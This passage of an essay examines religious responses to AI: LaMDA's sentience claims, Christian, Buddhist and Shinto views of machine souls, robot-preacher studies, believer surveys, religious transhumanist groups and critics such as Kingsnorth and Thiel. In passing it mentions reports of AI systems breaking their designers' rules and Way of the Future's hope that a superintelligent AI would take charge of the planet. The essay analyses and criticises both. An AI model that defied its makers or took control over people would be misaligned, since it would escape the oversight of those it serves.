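He argued first that God can put a soul wherever he likes. Alan Turing had given religious critics much the same reply in 1950, when he suggested that people who build thinking machines would no more usurp God's power than parents do, since both would provide homes for souls that God creates. His second argument was that sentience has no accepted scientific definition, so people inevitably draw on their personal or religious beliefs. Theos' *Is there anybody in there?* (2022) finds some merit in the second argument, although it describes the chatbot's conversation as obviously imitative.

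Google replied that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and no one else had reached this conclusion. Its spokesman said it made no sense to treat such models as human. According to Lemoine, one vice-president laughed at him and said Google did not take souls seriously. The company fired him in July for breaking its employment and data security rules, and called his claims "wholly unfounded" (CNN, 2022).

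Google was probably right about LaMDA, though counting unconvinced engineers is a poor argument. Developers train such programs on huge amounts of human writing, in which many people describe their souls and their fear of death, so a program would be likely to produce sentences like these whether or not it felt anything. Lemoine's theological argument doesn't show that LaMDA has a soul, because God's freedom to give a chatbot a soul makes it only possible that he has done so, and the same is true of any other machine.

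Many Christians would also reject the idea that a soul could move into a machine. Aquinas taught that the soul is the form of a living body, roughly what makes it one organism rather than a heap of matter. Catholic teaching keeps this idea and adds that God creates each human soul directly. On this view, a data centre cannot have a soul because it is not an organism. Christians who think the soul is a substance separate from the body, as Descartes did, have less reason to rule out a machine with a soul.

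The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel, a founder of the Oxford Centre for Mission Studies, denied that AI can become conscious in a paper he gave to an online meeting of the Evangelical Fellowship of India on 16 October 2026. According to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*, he holds that AI processes information and cannot become conscious as its makers are. This is one theologian's opinion, not binding doctrine. He also connected reports of AI systems breaking their designers' rules with the biblical story of human disobedience. The two claims fit together a little awkwardly, since Adam could disobey because he understood the command, while something with no inner life can presumably only malfunction. Samuel may mean only that makers can lose control of what they make.

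By 2026 Christopher Olah, a cofounder of Anthropic, was raising the possibility that AI could be conscious, which Google had dismissed. He spoke at the presentation of Pope Leo's encyclical, and Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious* reports that he argued for the possibility to the Vatican. In November Sullivan (2026), in *Dignity vs. consciousness*, responded from a Catholic perspective in the Jesuit magazine America, arguing that human minds do more than process information because they grasp truth, goodness and beauty, which are objective features of reality. The argument is old and serious, but a sceptic will want to know how to distinguish grasping a truth from reliably producing it.

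Scientists cannot settle this question for theologians. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes theories of consciousness as multiplying instead of converging. In the studies it reviews, ordinary people attribute some sentience to AI, but usually less than to an ant, and they mostly treat a chatbot's claims to have feelings as pretence. They also seem to give emotions more moral weight than intelligence. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 44% of 767 members of the public said that having emotions contributes "a great deal" to deserving moral consideration, while 25% said the same of intelligence.

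### Rebirth without a soul

Buddhists generally deny that anybody has a permanent soul, so a machine cannot be inferior to humans for lacking one. In an ancient dialogue, the monk Nagasena tells King Milinda that "chariot" is only a convenient name for wheels, axle and frame in working order. In the same way, "person" is a name for a body, feelings, perceptions, habits and consciousness, with no self that owns them. Rebirth can also cross species, and the Buddha is often an animal in the stories of his past lives.

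But Nagasena's list of parts includes consciousness, and traditional Buddhists do not think that matter produces it. They believe that a stream of consciousness from an earlier life joins the new body. Whether a machine could be a person then depends on whether such a stream could join it. In 1987, the Dalai Lama discussed this with scientists in conversations that Jeremy Hayward and Francisco Varela published as *Gentle Bridges*. He said he could not rule out that a stream of consciousness might enter a computer if the physical conditions and the karma were right, and he joked about a scientist who works with computers all his life being reborn as one.

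He sounds less open in the University of Oxford's *Faith meets code* (2026), where he says that AI systems depend on the human mind and "cannot keep up" with it however sophisticated they become. The two remarks are compatible, because in 1987 he was considering where a being might be reborn and later he was assessing tools that people have built. Neither remark is a ruling for Buddhists in general.

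Masahiro Mori, the Japanese roboticist who described the "uncanny valley", argued in *The Buddha in the Robot* that robots have buddha-nature, the potential to become a buddha. This is less surprising given that some East Asian Buddhists had long believed the same of grasses and trees. A being with buddha-nature need not be conscious or a person now, so Mori's claim does not imply that robots are either.

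All this weakens human primacy, or at least the claim that humans have a nature no machine could have. Buddhists restore some of it by teaching that a human birth is rare and precious. The Buddha compared its likelihood to the chance that a blind turtle, surfacing once a century, would put its head through a yoke drifting on the ocean. Humans suffer enough to want liberation and are comfortable enough to practise for it, whereas animals cannot follow the teaching and gods are too contented to seek liberation.

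The value of being human therefore lies in the opportunity to understand why we suffer and to let go of craving. If a machine could also suffer and do this, being born as that machine might be equally precious. But many successionists hope for a successor that is immensely powerful, long-lived and free of pain, which sounds more like a Buddhist god. Buddhists would consider it worse placed to let go of craving than a tired human in pain who has met a good teacher.

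In Buddhist teaching, human extinction would remove a rare chance of awakening, although the beings who are now human would be reborn elsewhere. Buddhist scriptures also foretell a future buddha, Maitreya, who will teach human beings in a distant age. This prophecy counts against AI permanently replacing humanity, but less firmly than the Christian belief in a final judgement does, because in Buddhist cosmology whole worlds perish and form again.

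### The robot preacher at Kodaiji

Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto more than 400 years old, has used a robot preacher called Mindar since 2019. Mindar looks like the bodhisattva of mercy and always delivers the same 25-minute sermon on the Heart Sutra, turning its head and torso towards different parts of the room. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) compared visitors who had just heard Mindar with visitors who had just heard a human preacher in the next building.

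They analysed answers from 398 people. Each received 1,000 yen, about eight dollars, and could give any of it back to the temple. Some 80% of those who had heard the human preacher gave something, compared with 68% of those who had heard Mindar. Visitors also rated the human as more credible, at 3.51 out of 5 compared with 3.12. The difference in giving appeared among people who thought highly of human preachers and nearly disappeared among those who did not.

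Visitors had chosen which building to enter, and the two groups differed from the start. In Mindar's audience, 39% believed in God, compared with 62% in the other. The sermons also differed. The effect on giving remained after the researchers adjusted for religious belief and earlier donations, but adjustment cannot remove every difference between the groups.

They therefore ran an experiment with 239 visitors to a Taoist temple in Singapore. A robot preached on some days and a human on others, in random order, and both gave the same sermon from the *Tao Te Ching*. People who heard the robot donated about a quarter less and were less willing to hand out flyers. They rated the robot more than a point lower for credibility and thought less of the temple. This is much better evidence, although the study lasted only two weeks, so a few unusual days could have affected the result.

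Jackson and colleagues attribute the difference to what preachers sacrifice. A monk who stays celibate shows that he believes what he preaches, but a robot has nothing to sacrifice. In a third study, conducted online, people found robot preachers less credible partly because they saw less of a mind in them. Worshippers therefore seem to want a preacher who is a person, and don't seem to see a robot as one. However, Mindar could only recite, and visitors might respond differently to a machine that could answer them when they were grieving.

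### Does Shinto make Japan welcome machine persons?

According to a popular theory, the Japanese accept robots easily because of Shinto. In Shinto, *kami* (gods or spirits) can dwell in mountains, trees and waterfalls, and sometimes in objects such as mirrors and swords, so on this theory they may dwell in robots too.

Some Japanese practices seem to fit with Shinto. People take broken sewing needles to shrines and temples and thank them by pushing them into soft tofu. Owners of Sony's robot dog, Aibo, have held funerals for dogs beyond repair. But the best-known Aibo funerals took place at a Buddhist temple, and Mori drew on Buddhism as well. Jackson and colleagues point out that Japanese people often take part in both traditions without feeling loyal to either, which makes it hard to attribute any particular practice or idea to Shinto.

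It is also doubtful that the Japanese are unusually fond of robots. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues surveyed 467 people in seven countries for a 2007 study and found that the Japanese were less positive about robots than their reputation suggests. The Americans were the most positive, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts, although about half the participants came from online communities of Aibo enthusiasts, so the sample did not represent any country's population. South Korea has more industrial robots per factory worker than Japan and has no Shinto tradition of its own. Comic-book heroes such as Astro Boy, a shortage of workers and decades of government promotion may explain Japanese interest in robots at least as well as Shinto does.

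Another problem with the theory is that having a spirit doesn't make something a person. People make offerings to a waterfall with a *kami*, but they don't give it the right to vote or inherit property. Shinto may well make it natural to treat a robot with courtesy, but that doesn't give robots the same standing as people, and it is no reason to let them govern or to do without the families who maintain the shrines.

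### What believers tell pollsters

Recent surveys of believers are mostly American and mostly about AI in religious life. In *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians*, from the research firm Barna, 65% of practising Christians and 79% of pastors in the US say they are concerned about AI "beginning to act as a replacement for God". Practising Christians are more worried than pastors about AI replacing pastors, by 72% to 63%. Even so, around 60% of church leaders told Barna in another survey that they personally used AI at least a few times a month, according to Christian Daily International's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*.

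Lifeway Research, a Southern Baptist-affiliated firm, surveyed 1,200 Protestant churchgoers online in September 2025. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity* reports that 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, including 67% of those with evangelical beliefs and 55% of the rest. Lifeway Research's *American Churchgoers Sept 2025 AI Report* (2026) counts people as having evangelical beliefs only if they strongly agree with four statements, such as that the Bible is the highest authority for what they believe. Stricter belief therefore goes with somewhat more concern, though the answers don't show what people were worried about.

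*Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (Church Times, 2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 Americans. The survey found that 73% wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith, and that respondents also did not want it making decisions about how to govern the country. These results do not distinguish between religions.

None of these survey questions is about succession or whether a machine could have a soul. A Christian who fears that people will worship a chatbot might still be content for one to administer taxes. The surveys also have no comparable data on Muslims, Jews, Buddhists or followers of Shinto.

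The Cultural Research Center's *American Worldview Inventory 2026* (2026) offers some indirect evidence about the beliefs behind human primacy. It found that 70% of US adults identified as Christian, but only 57% agreed that humans are God's creation, made in his image, fallen and in need of redemption. Only 27% considered human life sacred, and about as many thought it had no intrinsic value. The 57% may understate belief in the image of God, since someone who accepts the image but rejects the fall could not agree with the whole statement. Even so, many Americans apparently do not share the belief that their churches base their case against succession on.

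## Salvation by technology: religious supporters and critics

Most of the traditions that give humans a special place also teach that humans are unfinished. Christians expect to rise from the dead in bodies that no longer age, and Buddhists hope to be free of craving. Believers can therefore hardly object to transhumanists just for wanting people to become something better. Their objections are usually about who can raise humans above their present state, and how. A few small religious movements think humans can do much of this themselves with technology.

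### The Mormon Transhumanist Association

Lincoln Cannon, a philosopher and software engineer, co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006 and was its president for ten years. The association's *About Us* page lists 1,268 members, while the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has nearly 18 million, according to Deseret News (2026). The association is independent of the Church, and *Charitable Cyborgs*, an essay in the magazine Wayfare, places it at the margins of the Latter-day Saint community.

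Its starting point is much less marginal. FairMormon's *Becoming Like God* quotes an essay in which the Church teaches that every person has "seeds of divinity" and that, just as children can grow up to be like their parents, humans can become like their Heavenly Father through Christ's atonement. Other Christians have used similar language. BYU-Idaho's *Becoming Like God* notes that Irenaeus wrote in the second century that Christ became what we are so that we might become what he is. In *Doctrine and Covenants Theology, Eastern Orthodoxy Terminology*, a Brigham Young University teacher quotes a Greek Orthodox writer's statement that we are each "destined to become a god", which he asks his students to guess the source of.

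When Orthodox and Catholic Christians speak of becoming like God, they mean that humans can share in God's life while remaining creatures. The Mormon Transhumanist Association means something more literal. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, spirit is a kind of matter, God has a body, and humans can grow into beings of the same kind as God. If becoming like God is partly a physical process that follows natural laws, engineers might be able to help with it. The association's members therefore affirm that science and technology are "among the means ordained of God" for raising humans to this state.

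Cannon's best-known contribution is an argument he first worked out with Joseph West in 2008. He addresses it to people who already expect a superhuman future, and tries to show that they should also trust in God. The latest version, which Cannon (2026), in *New God Argument Version 4.0*, sets out, goes roughly like this:

1. Our civilisation probably will not die out before it becomes superhuman.
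2. Either it probably will die out first, or it will probably centralise power once it is superhuman, or superhuman civilisations are probably more compassionate than we are.
3. It will probably spread power out instead of centralising it.
4. So superhuman civilisations are probably more compassionate than we are.
5. Either our civilisation probably will die out first, or it probably will not create many worlds that repeat its evolutionary history, or a superhuman civilisation probably created our world.
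6. It probably will create many such worlds.
7. So a superhuman civilisation probably created our world.
8. Putting 4 and 7 together, we should trust in a compassionate creator, which may qualify as God.

Step 5 generalises Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. If one original civilisation creates 999 worlds that repeat its history, and nobody can tell which kind of world they live in, then everyone in the thousand worlds should think they probably live in a created one.

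The philosopher Marek Wójtowicz (2025) analysed an earlier version of the argument in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*. He found the logic valid if "probably" means a chance of more than 50%, and Cannon accepts that reading. But on that reading, someone could accept every step and still think that a compassionate creator is unlikely. For example, if steps 4 and 7 are each 60% likely and independent, the chance that both are true is only 36%.

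Step 2 looks like the weakest premise. Cannon defends it by arguing that superhuman beings who share power would have to cooperate to a degree "practically indistinguishable from compassion". Wójtowicz called the reasoning behind the earlier version of this step "hardly convincing", and the new wording does not seem to help much. Beings who cooperate with their equals need not be kind to anyone weaker. Danish farmers have run successful cooperatives for well over a century, and they send millions of pigs to slaughter every year. A superhuman civilisation might treat humans in a similar way.

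The two halves of the argument are also in tension, because step 4 makes step 6 less likely. A very compassionate civilisation might refuse to repeat evolutionary history, with all its famines and dead infants. Latter-day Saints have a partial answer. In their account of a council in heaven before the world began, God chose a plan that left people free to fail, because otherwise they could not grow. This may explain the cruelty people choose, but it does less to explain suffering that nobody chooses, such as a child's bone cancer.

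Wójtowicz objects that it is contradictory for superhumanity to be both humanity's descendant and its creator. This objection fails because, as Cannon (2025) replies in *Marek Wójtowicz on the New God Argument*, these would be different generations, just as a person can be both somebody's child and somebody's parent.

Of the four cases, the association welcomes transformation, and it wants humans carried forward. It calls death an enemy to overcome, and some members hope to help Christ raise the dead. Step 1 of the argument is looser than this. In the version Wójtowicz examined, Cannon defined posthumanity as humanity's evolutionary descendant. Moravec thought of robots as humanity's offspring, so a reader of Moravec could count a world of machines as a success. Step 3, however, counts against rule by AI, because a single AI governing everyone would be the centralised power Cannon wants to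 avoid.

The association also applies the story of the heavenly council to AI systems. It would rather mentor them towards moral maturity than merely program them to obey, which is close to shared standing. The story is not a very reassuring model for AI safety, since in Latter-day Saint scripture a third of the spirits then rebelled.

Leaders of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints discuss AI in more practical terms. The Church's *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that AI may help members research or edit a talk but cannot replace inspiration or the work of seeking it. It also says that local leaders should not rely on AI for medical, financial or legal advice. In a June 2026 video described by Deseret News (2026), the apostle Gerrit W. Gong asked whether AI could replace God and replied that it can answer questions but "cannot answer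 prayers". He also said that as machines make some kinds of intelligence easy to obtain, people should define themselves by qualities such as love, humility and forgiveness.

None of this directly contradicts the association, because the Church has no official position on transhumanism. Another apostle, David A. Bednar, has taught that advances such as AI are part of God hastening his work. But the leaders present AI as a tool for people already seeking God, and do not suggest that technology could make anyone more like him.

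### The Christian Transhumanist Association

Micah Redding called for a broader Christian group in 2013, and 24 other people signed a statement of interest. The Christian Transhumanist Association gained legal recognition in Tennessee in 2014 and began its first membership drive the next year with about 14 people. Its stated purpose was "participating with God in the redemption, reconciliation, and renewal of the world". Its first major donation was $1,200 for a project that supplies warmers for newborns.

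As the donation suggests, much of what this group calls transhumanism is what other Christians call medicine. Redding also makes a larger claim, quoted in Peters (2024), that technology may be "an outworking of the Imago Dei", the image of God, and an imitation of how God creates. The association's affirmation, which Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 4. Evangelical?* discusses, describes becoming "more human" by using technology and following Christ. It therefore accepts a mild transformation, in which people are healthier and live longer but are still human, and does not support replacement.

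Some Christians reject even this. When Russell Moore led the Southern Baptists' public-policy arm, he compared Christian transhumanists to "a carnivorous vegan society", according to GodReports' *‘Christian transhumanist’ engages scientists about the future*. He said that Scripture tells people how to transcend death, and that their own technology is not the way. David Winyard, apparently one of the association's founding members, also became a critic. In *Transhumanism*, he argues that transhumanists want to overturn moral and physical boundaries that God has set. That describes Moravec fairly, but a heated cot for a premature baby also pushes back a physical boundary, and few Christians would object to it.

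### Way of the Future

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded Way of the Future in California in 2015. Wired magazine made it public two years later. In its legal papers he described its aim as the realisation and worship of "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". He thought that something a billion times smarter than the smartest human would deserve to be called a god, though he did not mean that a computer had created the universe.

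Levandowski expected such an AI to take charge of the planet and wanted the handover to be peaceful. He told Wired he hoped it would treat humans as beloved elders and decide that "humans should still have rights, even though I'm in charge". His scheme has AI ruling over humans and includes no way for them to reach a higher state.

The church also suggested on its website that it might matter for machines to know who had been friendly to their cause. This is a poor reason for reverence. Praise is unnecessary unless an AI would hold a grudge against people who had not praised it, and nobody should help such an AI to power.

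The church never had a building or regular services. Levandowski closed it in 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund. In 2023 he told Bloomberg that he was reviving it and that a couple of thousand people were involved. No other figure is available, and his does not show how many of those people are worshippers.

### Terasem and BINA48

Martine Rothblatt, who founded a satellite radio company and a pharmaceutical company, started Terasem with her wife, Bina, in 2004. They call it a "transreligion", which people can join without leaving their current religion. Its four principles are that life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential. The third means that people are gradually making God by building technology that holds more knowledge, reaches further and does more good.

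Terasem's practical project is the mindfile, a digital store of a person's photographs, letters, interviews and opinions. Rothblatt expects future software to turn a good enough mindfile into a conscious copy of the person, which could later receive a new body. Terasem's LifeNaut project has reported tens of thousands of accounts, but accounts are free and their holders do not necessarily share Terasem's beliefs.

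In 2010 Hanson Robotics finished building BINA48, a talking robot head and shoulders modelled on Bina Rothblatt and based on more than 100 hours of her recorded recollections and beliefs. Journalists who interviewed it in its early years got many confused answers and an occasional moving story about Bina's family. In 2017 BINA48 completed a university course on the philosophy of love. The robot shows that a machine can use recordings to imitate some of a person's memories and turns of phrase. Today's language models could do this far better with the same recordings, but a better imitation would not show that the robot feels anything or that it is Bina.

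The second point does not depend on any theory of consciousness. Bina Rothblatt was alive when the engineers switched the robot on, and she did not begin to see through its cameras. Martine Rothblatt argues in *Virtually Human* (2014) that a person and a conscious copy could be one identity in two places. However, if a man wanted to keep his house and his copy wanted to sell it, they would seem to be two people. The mindfile also contains only what somebody recorded, which makes it a much weaker basis for survival than Moravec's operation, in which the surgeon copies the brain.

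Terasem aims to carry humans into the future by transforming them. But if the copies are different people, members who joined in order to survive would still die, and well-behaved machines that keep their personal records would replace them.

### The charge of idolatry

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* calls it idolatry to put something humans have made in God's place. It warns that AI may tempt people more than the idols in the Bible did, because AI seems to speak, while those idols had mouths but could not. It also says that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, and so become slaves to their own work.

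This fits Way of the Future almost exactly, and it also fits Terasem, which expects people to build its God. It fits Cannon less well, because he argues that an older civilisation made us. A Catholic would have a different objection to Cannon's God: a being that evolved inside a universe is one more creature, however kind and powerful, and does not explain where the universe came from.

People can obey an AI without worshipping it, so the charge of idolatry does not by itself exclude rule by AI. But the Vatican also warns against treating AI as an "Other" greater than humanity with which to "share existence and responsibilities". That warning could apply even to someone who has never prayed but wants a superintelligence to run the country.

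The Vatican also accuses transhumanists and posthumanists of treating the body as an obstacle. This criticism again fits Terasem better than the Mormon association, whose God has a body. *Antiqua et nova* describes technological progress as part of God's plan for creation, so the Vatican is not condemning technology itself.

### Can grace work through tools?

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo agrees with transhumanists that human life can go beyond its present state. He accepts that Christians hope for something "more than human", but holds that people receive it by grace, God's free gift, and cannot reach it by technique.

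Christian transhumanists reply that God may give grace through tools. The Mormon Transhumanist Association regards grace as what makes human effort possible, so the two need not compete. Bradford, in *Transhumanism as Grace*, asks what God expects people to do with the gift they have already received. Ordinary Christian practice partly supports this view. A woman who recovers from a heart operation can thank both God and the surgeon, and Catholics believe that God gives grace through water, bread, wine and oil.

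This is a good answer about healing, but it does not extend to becoming like God, which in Catholic and Orthodox teaching means sharing in God's life, above all in his love. A drug that stopped ageing would work just as well on a cruel man as on a saint, and the cruel man might grow crueller over a longer life. The water of baptism is not a counterexample, because Christians do not think it works by its chemistry. Technology might give people more time and clearer minds to respond to God, but they would still have to respond.

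Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 9* concludes that neither Eastern nor Western theologians are likely to accept technology as a means to this final transformation. Mormon transhumanists can resist this conclusion more easily than other Christians because they don't sharply distinguish the kind of being God is from the kind humans are. The disagreement over technology is therefore largely an old disagreement about how different God is from humans.

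### Paul Kingsnorth's refusal

Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and former environmental campaigner, joined the Orthodox Church in 2021. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he uses "the Machine" to mean a way of life that combines technology, money and state power. He thinks it uproots people from their past, community, place and prayers, and gives them science, the self, sex and the screen instead. He sees AI as the latest stage of an attempt to become gods without God, which Christians trace to the serpent's promise in Eden.

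Kingsnorth, more than most religious critics, believes successionists when they say they want to replace humanity. He also believes that something spiritually dark may be at work through their machines. He proposes a kind of asceticism in which some people give up modern technology as far as they can, while others keep using it but decide which devices to refuse. He speaks for himself in this, not for the Orthodox Church.

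The Mormon transhumanists answer general complaints against technology by saying that clothing and fire are technologies too and helped to shape the human body. Kingsnorth does not need to reject fire, because a person can set a limit without proving that it belongs exactly there. A more serious difficulty is that refusing technology protects a household or a monastery better than it protects a species. If Ireland handed its government to an AI, the AI would also govern a farmer in Galway who had never owned a smartphone. Refusal might work politically if very many people joined in, but they would need laws and treaties as well as self-discipline.

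### Peter Thiel and the Antichrist

The investor Peter Thiel fears laws and treaties. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the great deceiver of Christian prophecy, and recordings reached several newspapers. Thiel, who calls himself a Christian, argued roughly that people's fear of nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI will lead them to welcome a world government that promises "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. He argued that this government will have to stop scientific progress and control everyone to keep its promise. He therefore thinks the Antichrist of this century would be an opponent of science, and he named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples of the type.

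Thiel's argument is partly reasonable, since a worldwide ban on superintelligence would need inspectors with real power, and a government that nobody can leave would be dangerous. But international inspectors have monitored nuclear material since the 1950s without becoming a world state. By Thiel's reasoning, the Christian and Jewish leaders who drew a "red line" at superintelligence in Rome that same October would also be preparing the way for the Antichrist. A superintelligent AI that governed everyone, allowed no appeal and promised safety would match his description of the Antichrist more closely than Greta Thunberg does, a possibility he seems to overlook.

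The columnist Ross Douthat raised a similar problem in the June 2025 interview in which Thiel hesitated over whether the human race should endure. He suggested that an Antichrist might find the surveillance tools of Palantir, a company Thiel co-founded, very useful. Thiel said that was not what he was doing. Earlier, after agreeing that humanity should survive, Thiel had argued that Christians should fault transhumanism for not going far enough, because it changes the body and leaves the soul alone. This suggests that he wants humanity transformed rather than replaced. Douthat answered that Christianity promises a perfected body and soul through God's grace, and that someone who tries to achieve this alone with machines is likely to end badly. Pope Leo makes the same point.

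Biblical scholars have a simpler objection to the lectures. In the New Testament, the word "antichrist" appears only in two letters of John, who uses it for people who deny Christ, several of them already alive when he wrote. John does not mention a world government or a ban on science. Thiel has to combine these verses with others from Daniel, Thessalonians and Revelation. Many Christians have done the same and reached very different conclusions about whom to fear.

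Wolfgang Palaver, a Catholic theologian at Innsbruck who has discussed these ideas with Thiel for years, has long criticised one of Thiel's main sources, the German jurist Carl Schmitt. Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, was preoccupied with the *katechon*, a mysterious figure in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians who holds back the final evil, and looked for political powers that could fill that role.
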